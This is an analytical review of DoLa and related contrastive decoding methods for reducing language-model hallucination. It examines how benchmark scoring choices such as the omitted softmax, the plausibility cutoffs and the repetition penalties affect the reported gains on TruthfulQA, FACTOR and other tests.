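$$S(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

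Three measures use these scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores higher than every false one. MC3 is the share of true answers that score higher than every false answer. MC2 is the share of probability that goes to the true answers, averaged over questions:

$$\mathrm{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} e^{S(a)}}{\sum_{a \in \text{all}} e^{S(a)}}.$$

MC2 can rise without any change in how the answers rank. Suppose a false answer scores −10 and two true answers score −11 each, which gives an MC2 of 0.42. If the gap between the false and true scores shrinks from 1 to 0.5, MC2 rises to 0.55, although the false answer still has the highest score. Every extra token also lowers $S$, so ordinary scoring favours short answers.

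FACTOR gives the model a long passage and four possible continuations, only one of which is factually correct. The score is the share of passages for which the model assigns the correct continuation the highest probability, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Its two main subsets come from news articles and Wikipedia.

TruthfulQA also has an open-ended version, in which the model writes its own answer and a second model rates whether it is true and whether it is informative. The answer "I have no comment" counts as fully true but not at all informative.

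### DoLa's scores in 2023

Chuang and colleagues tested the four original LLaMA models. Each cell gives the score with ordinary decoding, then the score with DoLa.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR News | FACTOR Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 |
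| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 |

The large gains are in MC2 and MC3. MC1, which measures whether the model gives the best answer the highest probability, rose clearly only in the smallest model. Chuang and colleagues consider MC1 more prone to fluctuation because it scores each question all or nothing. The FACTOR gains are smaller but consistent.

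In the open-ended version, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. But in LLaMA-33B, truthfulness alone fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent, and the combined score rose partly because the model declined to answer only 8.2 per cent of questions, down from 38.1 per cent. The share of informative answers that were true also rose in all four models, from about 28 to 42 per cent in LLaMA-7B and from 46 to 53 per cent in LLaMA-33B.

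DoLa also helped on tasks that need less recall. It raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and by 1 to 3 points on GSM8K's arithmetic problems in every model but the smallest. These two results are harder to interpret because the repetition penalty raised DoLa's scores and lowered those of ordinary decoding.

Chuang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate chatbot answers for grammar and cohesion, and told it to ignore factual accuracy. DoLa's average rating was higher in three of the four models. For LLaMA-33B, for example, it was 7.84 compared with 6.89. GPT-4 may not have ignored accuracy entirely. But if DoLa makes text more grammatical and cohesive, it does more than bring out facts, and a judge could mistake some of that improvement for better knowledge.

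### What the original controls show

Chuang and colleagues also ran variants of DoLa that subtract other layers. These are the results for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA:

| What the score subtracts | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| Layer 0, the word embedding | 31.6 | 61.7 | 30.1 |
| The most divergent of all even layers | 32.0 | 63.9 | 31.2 |
| The most divergent of layers 16 to 30 (DoLa) | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
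| Layer 30 for every token | 34.5 | 68.3 | 40.0 |

Subtracting the embedding's prediction produces about nine-tenths of DoLa's gain in MC1 and MC2, and falls short of the full method by about five questions in MC1. This variant isolates the combined effect of all 32 layers, so its gain can't show that any facts first appear in the late layers. The scores barely differ between isolating the contribution of the upper half of the network and isolating that of the whole network.

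The result for layer 30 looks like better evidence for late facts, because this contrast contains only what the last two layers add. LLaMA-13B gave a similar result, scoring best with layer 38 of 40. In the two larger models, however, a fixed layer had no consistent advantage, and the best layer depended on which half of the questions the researchers used to choose it. For LLaMA-65B, layer 36 scored best on one half and layer 72 on the other.

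The best layer to subtract also depends on the benchmark. On FACTOR, the best fixed layers were 2 and 10 for LLaMA-7B and between 2 and 8 for the larger models. Chuang and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's short answers depend on a few factual words, while FACTOR's long continuations contain many ordinary words that need no contrast with a high layer. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The FACTOR results weaken the argument that a gain from subtracting layer 30 shows that the last two layers supply facts, because FACTOR also tests factual accuracy and subtracting a layer near the bottom works best there. On GSM8K, layer 10 was best for one sample of problems and layer 2 for another, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

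Choosing the layer at random gave mixed results on FACTOR. In the three larger models, random choice scored 1.5 to 7.8 points below ordinary decoding. In LLaMA-7B it scored 1.0 to 1.7 points above, although Chuang and colleagues describe it as worse in general. The experiment shows that a bad choice of layer can lower the score, but not why good choices work. Chuang and colleagues also don't specify whether the random layers came from the range they had already selected for DoLa, so the comparison may have been uneven.

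DoLa lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, from 41.0 to 22.2 per cent on FACTOR News and from 31.6 to 20.9 per cent on FACTOR Wiki. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ much. If the early and final predictions were nearly the same, the contrast would be close to zero for every token and would erase most of the model's own ranking. That could explain why accuracy fell to slightly below chance, regardless of how many facts the model had learned. GPT-2's tied embeddings are another possible cause, since a readout of its lowest layers tends to return the input token. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for this reason when they tested MPT-7B, and DoLa raised that model's open-ended combined score from 26.6 to 46.0.

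### How the scoring favoured longer answers

For the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and only there, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax that normally turns the layer contrast into probabilities, because the scores were higher without it. They disclosed this in an appendix. Without the softmax, an answer's score is the plain sum of its tokens' contrasts:

$$S'(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{q_L(a_i)}{q_M(a_i)}.$$

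If the early distribution is nearly uniform over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, then $q_M(a_i) \approx 1/V$ and

$$S'(a) \approx S(a) + n \ln V.$$

LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so every token adds about 10.4 nats to the answer's score. In an invented example, a false answer has five tokens and a log-probability of −8, and a true one has twelve tokens and a log-probability of −25. Under ordinary scoring, the false answer leads by 17 nats. The sum without a softmax is about 43.9 for the false answer and 99.5 for the true one. The true answer now scores higher because it is longer, and the early layer has contributed no information.

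Da Silva and colleagues identified this bias and showed that it can raise scores without using any early layer. They took the final logits, shifted them so that the smallest was zero, added a constant and summed the results without a softmax. Adding a positive constant raised MC1, MC2 and MC3, and subtracting one lowered them. A constant of 20 worked best. They found that the right answer to some TruthfulQA questions is also the longest, and the added constant makes the model appear to get these right.

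Restoring the softmax lowers DoLa's MC2 score in LLaMA-7B from 63.8 to 52.2, removing half of the gain over ordinary decoding. MC3 falls from 32.1 to 28.2, still well above the baseline of 19.2, and MC1 barely changes, from 32.2 to 31.9. So the length bonus accounts for much of the MC2 gain but not for the whole improvement in this model. The controls with the embedding and with layer 30 are harder to interpret because Chuang and colleagues report their scores only without the softmax. The FACTOR results don't have this problem.

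The plausibility cutoff also works differently in multiple-choice tests, where the answers are fixed in advance and may contain improbable tokens. Giving such a token a score of minus infinity would rule out the whole answer, so Chuang and colleagues used −1,000 instead. An answer with two tokens below the cutoff will therefore almost always score lower than an answer with one, regardless of the contrast between layers. Because the cutoff alone could raise or lower accuracy, a fair control would apply it without subtracting the early-layer predictions.

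Da Silva and colleagues tried several cutoffs with the softmax in place. Without a cutoff, LLaMA-7B scored 31.8 on MC1, almost exactly the score Chuang and colleagues got with a softmax. With the standard cutoff of one-tenth, it scored 25.5, about the same as ordinary decoding. The near match suggests that the original multiple-choice scores may also come from a run without an effective cutoff. If so, DoLa's MC1 gain comes from a setting that nobody would use for writing, since contrastive decoding without a cutoff produces text very unlike a person's. However, the formula in Da Silva and colleagues' paper applies the cutoff to the early probability instead of the final one. This is probably a misprint, but if their code did the same, their scores with a cutoff would be weak evidence about DoLa.

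### Ten models instead of one family

Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from seven families, always with the softmax. For each model, they report the layer range and cutoff that gave the highest MC1 on TruthfulQA or accuracy on FACTOR. Choosing settings this way should favour DoLa. The scores below are percentages, with ordinary decoding first.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
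| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 19 → 28 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 18 → 23 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 21 → 21 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 19 → 19 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 30 → 30 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 27 → 27 | 83 → 82 |
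| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 28 → 28 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 33 → 30 | 82 → 82 |

Only the original LLaMA improved on both benchmarks by more than about a point. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA and got worse on FACTOR. Da Silva and colleagues also cite two other teams that applied DoLa to fine-tuned models and saw little or no gain.

In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and OLMo, all three TruthfulQA scores are the same to two digits with and without DoLa, and the best setting for each model had no cutoff. Subtracting a different early prediction would probably have changed at least some scores, so the early distributions in these models may have been nearly uniform, which would leave DoLa nothing to subtract. If so, the early readout failed, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether late layers add facts. The Qwen models seem to be a different case,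 because the subtraction made their scores worse.

### How little Llama 3.1 has in common with its own early readout

*PruneCD* reports that on 1,000 prompts from TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's final distribution had an average entropy of 1.37 nats, compared with 11.75 for DoLa's nearly uniform early distribution. The top 25 tokens of the two distributions had an average of only 0.43 tokens in common. In one example, the two lists shared no tokens, and every token in the early list had a probability of about one in 100,000.

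*PruneCD* instead obtains the weaker prediction from the same model with a few layers removed. The vector still passes through the last layers before the unembedding, as in Zhu and colleagues' method. On average, the pruned model's prediction had an entropy of 2.27 nats and shared 15.50 of its top 25 tokens with the full model's. To decide which layers to remove, the researchers remove one at a time, measure how far MC1 falls on TruthfulQA's validation questions, and choose the layers whose removal lowers it most. In the illustrated example, these are layers 6, 7, 9 and 12 of 32.

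A contrast with this pruned model isolates what the removed layers contribute, directly or through the layers above them, rather than what late layers add. If the gains from it reflect factual knowledge, they are more consistent with the causal experiments that place recall in the lower and middle layers than with DoLa's rationale.

The open-ended TruthfulQA scores have two parts, truthfulness and informativeness, which need to be considered separately. The researchers used two fine-tuned Llama 2 models as judges because the original GPT-3 judge is no longer available.

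| Model | Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greedy | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DoLa | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PruneCD | 92.8 | 85.2 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Greedy | 84.8 | 44.7 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DoLa | 72.0 | 74.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PruneCD | 91.4 | 65.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Greedy | 73.4 | 51.3 | 37.6 |
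| Llama 3.2 1B | DoLa | 57.3 | 89.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PruneCD | 66.5 | 87.5 | 58.1 |

DoLa raised the product in all three models but lowered truthfulness in all three, so the last column alone does not show that it made the models more factual. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least 45.6 per cent of DoLa's answers were both true and informative, compared with at most 42.0 per cent for greedy decoding. But DoLa also answered many more questions. If every uninformative answer was a refusal that counted as true, about 69 per cent of DoLa's informative answers were true, compared with 73 per cent of greedy decoding's. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that declines less often also attempts harder questions.

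If the early distribution is almost uniform, DoLa should select the same tokens as greedy decoding, yet the two methods gave very different answers. The repetition penalty of 1.2 may be responsible. The instructions for this test include the sentence "I have no comment", and a penalty that covers words in the prompt would make the model less likely to repeat it. If greedy decoding ran without the penalty, the penalty could explain why DoLa refused less often, even if contrasting the layers had no effect. The penalty can't fully explain refusals on this test, however, because the pruned contrast used the same penalty and still often produced the phrase.

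Part of the pruned contrast's high score comes from the phrase "I have no comment". Llama 3.1 8B often wrote this and then gave a reason for its uncertainty, such as a lack of current data. The judges counted such answers as both true and informative. This may be a good way to answer, but it doesn't require the model to recall the fact in question.

TriviaQA is a better test of recall, because an answer must match the right name or date. Llama 3.1 8B gave an exact match on 67.0 per cent of 11,313 questions with greedy decoding, 67.3 per cent with DoLa and 67.5 per cent with the pruned contrast. On StrategyQA, DoLa lowered accuracy from 75.4 to 73.4 per cent. Apart from TruthfulQA, the pruned contrast's largest gain in this model was on arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent. The researchers gave the pruned model's log-probabilities a weight of 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA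 but only 0.1 to 0.3 on the other question sets. This suggests that a strong contrast works when popular answers are wrong but not on ordinary factual questions.

### Opposite uses of early layers

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) report in *Lower Layers Matter* that their method, LOL, makes models more accurate by adding an early-layer signal to the final score. They argue that a middle layer sometimes contains knowledge that the final layer has lost. Their result conflicts with the explanation that DoLa works because early layers lack facts. If that were so, rewarding tokens that early layers favor should make models less accurate.

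The method needs a second model. Chen and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the original on false answers, so that it hallucinates readily, and contrast the original with this copy. An existing method does so at the final layer only. LOL adds the same contrast at an earlier layer $\ell$, with a weight $\omega$ of at most one:

$$F_{\mathrm{LOL}}(v) = \log\frac{q_L(v)}{q^*_L(v)} + \omega \log\frac{q_\ell(v)}{q^*_\ell(v)},$$

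where $q^*$ is the hallucinating copy's distribution. (A further term repeats the final-layer contrast with an added instruction to focus on factual words.) DoLa subtracts $\log q_M(v)$, while LOL adds $\omega \log q_\ell(v)$.

On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 43.1 on MC1 with greedy decoding, 61.8 with the final-layer contrast, and 63.8 after Chen and colleagues added the early-layer contrast. In Mistral 7B Instruct, adding the early layer raised MC1 only from 62.6 to 63.0. Most of LOL's gain therefore comes from the hallucinating copy rather than the early layer. For the early-layer contrast, layers 24 and 28 of 32 worked better than lower ones.

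LOL and DoLa don't contradict each other outright, because LOL isolates the effect of the fine-tuning, which DoLa doesn't measure. In LOL, whatever the original and the copy share at layer $\ell$ cancels out, including a bias towards common words and most readout errors. Both could be right if the early distribution contains some useful information along with a large bias. A gain from using an early layer, whether by adding or subtracting, therefore can't settle whether that layer lacks the facts.

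Chen and colleagues also ran DoLa on three instruction-tuned models. In all three, MC2 rose by 4.5 to 6.2 points but MC1 fell, by 4 points in Llama 2 7B Chat and by 3 in Mistral. If DoLa made the models better at recognising the truth, it should not usually lower MC1, the share of questions on which the best answer scores highest. MC2 could rise while MC1 falls if DoLa changed the size of the gaps between answers' scores, or how the scoring treats length.

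*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, also compares two opposite rules. It keeps DoLa's subtraction but uses the model's attention weights to pick the early layer. The first rule picks the layer whose attention is most widely spread over the earlier tokens, and the second picks the layer whose attention is most concentrated. In LLaMA-7B, MC1 rose from 25.3 to 34.0 with the first rule, 33.4 with the second and 34.6 with DoLa's own rule. The rules do differ on the other measures in this model, and the concentrated-attention rule, which mostly picked layers 22 to 30, had the highest MC3 of the three. DoLa's rule picked layer 16 more than 80 per cent of the time, so its choice was nearly fixed in the original LLaMA too.

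In some newer models, the choice of which early layer to subtract made almost no difference. On Mistral 7B, DoLa's rule and three attention rules all gave an MC1 of 35.0 or 35.1 and an MC2 of 56.3 or 56.4, though some chose from the lower half of the layers and one from the upper half. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four gave an MC1 of 35.5 or 35.6 and an MC2 of 57.4 or 57.5. The early distributions in these two models are probably all close to uniform, since it barely matters which one is subtracted. The choice did matter in two smaller models, where MC1 ranged across the four rules from 29.3 to 35.0 in Phi-2 and from 28.3 to 34.3 in Gemma 2 2B.

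Yet in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection*, Mistral and Llama 3.1 score about four points higher on MC1 and eight points higher on MC2 than with ordinary decoding, whereas Da Silva and colleagues found no gain in the same version of Mistral. The most likely explanation is that Da Silva and colleagues applied the softmax, while *Attention-Guided Layer Selection* followed DoLa's evaluation procedure, which omits it on TruthfulQA. Without the softmax, a uniform early distribution would add the same bonus per token whichever layer it came from, so all the rules would gain equally by favouring longer answers.

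If the researchers also followed the original procedure on FACTOR, the length bonus can't explain the results there, because that test includes the softmax. Mistral's accuracy on FACTOR Wiki rose from 60.6 to between 64.4 and 64.6 per cent under all four rules, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose by a similar amount. On FACTOR News, the only part that Da Silva and colleagues tested, both models stayed within about a point of ordinary decoding. All four rules share the cutoff, and its penalty of 1,000 for each improbable token could change which continuation scores highest. Accuracy can also fall, as in Gemma 2 2B, where DoLa lowered it on FACTOR News from 67.7 to 46.5 per cent.

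### Controls from models that describe images

Research on vision-language models has tested contrastive decoding with controls that the DoLa experiments lack. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined three methods meant to stop models from reporting objects that aren't in a picture. All three subtract the same model's prediction under worse conditions, such as an image with added noise or a misleading instruction, from its normal prediction.

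Each subtraction was tested on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about objects to measure how far it moved LLaVA-v1.5-7B towards "yes" or "no". A useful correction should push false "yes" answers towards "no" and leave the true ones alone. The subtraction using the noisy image pushed 96.5 per cent of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes". The size of the push separated false from true answers with an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than chance. The other two methods reached 0.639 and 0.691, but their shifts didn't have the sizes and directions needed to correct the false answers.

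The researchers then replaced the subtraction with a constant, which they added to the gap between "yes" and "no" on every question. The best constant gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.5 for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They found it by searching on the benchmark, so its accuracy is somewhat inflated. Even so, adding a number that contains no information about any picture produced the kind of gain that had been reported.

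A test on longer descriptions replaced the subtraction with random noise of the same average and spread, and kept the plausibility cutoff. Descriptions mentioned an absent object 51.4 per cent of the time with this random substitute and 57.2 per cent with the noisy-image method. Plain sampling gave 57.4 per cent, the cutoff without any subtraction gave 53.4 per cent, and greedy decoding had the lowest rate, at 50.0 per cent. The apparent benefit of contrast came mainly from making sampling more like greedy decoding, as *The Mirage of Performance Gains* had found for yes-or-no questions.

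These results don't carry over directly to DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's prediction rather than a prediction from a damaged input. Both DoLa and the baseline used greedy decoding on TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K, so a shift towards greedy decoding can't explain DoLa's results there. It could explain some of the chatbot ratings, for which Chuang and colleagues used sampling. None of the DoLa experiments above replaces the early distribution with noise of the same size, so they can't show that the distribution's particular contents matter. The random-layer experiment comes closest, but it still chose only from real layers of the model.

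### What a higher score can show about mechanism

A higher score shows that the modified rule picks better answers on that benchmark. If the gain remains under a fair scoring method and the right controls, it also shows that the model had useful information that ordinary decoding did not use. LLaMA-7B's six-point gain on MC1 may be such a case, because it remains when the softmax is used. Its higher rate of true answers among the informative ones may be another. Neither result shows which layer supplied the information. The layer contrast combines a change in confidence, a penalty on words that the early layer scores highly, errors in the early readout and possibly facts, and a benchmark measures only their combined effect on the ranking.

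These components are especially hard to separate on TruthfulQA because any rule that lowers the scores of familiar answers has an advantage there. That advantage seems to shrink on ordinary questions about names and dates, since gains on TriviaQA were tiny and layer subtraction corrected few confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox*.

A benchmark could provide better evidence if researchers kept the softmax, cutoff and repetition penalty the same and changed only the distribution they subtract. Subtracting the early layer's distribution would have to work better than subtracting a uniform distribution, general word frequencies or matched noise, both on questions where the familiar answer is right and on questions where it is wrong. To support the claim that later layers add the facts, the gain should also persist when the subtracted layer comes before the first layer where a trained lens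 can read the answer, and disappear when it comes after.
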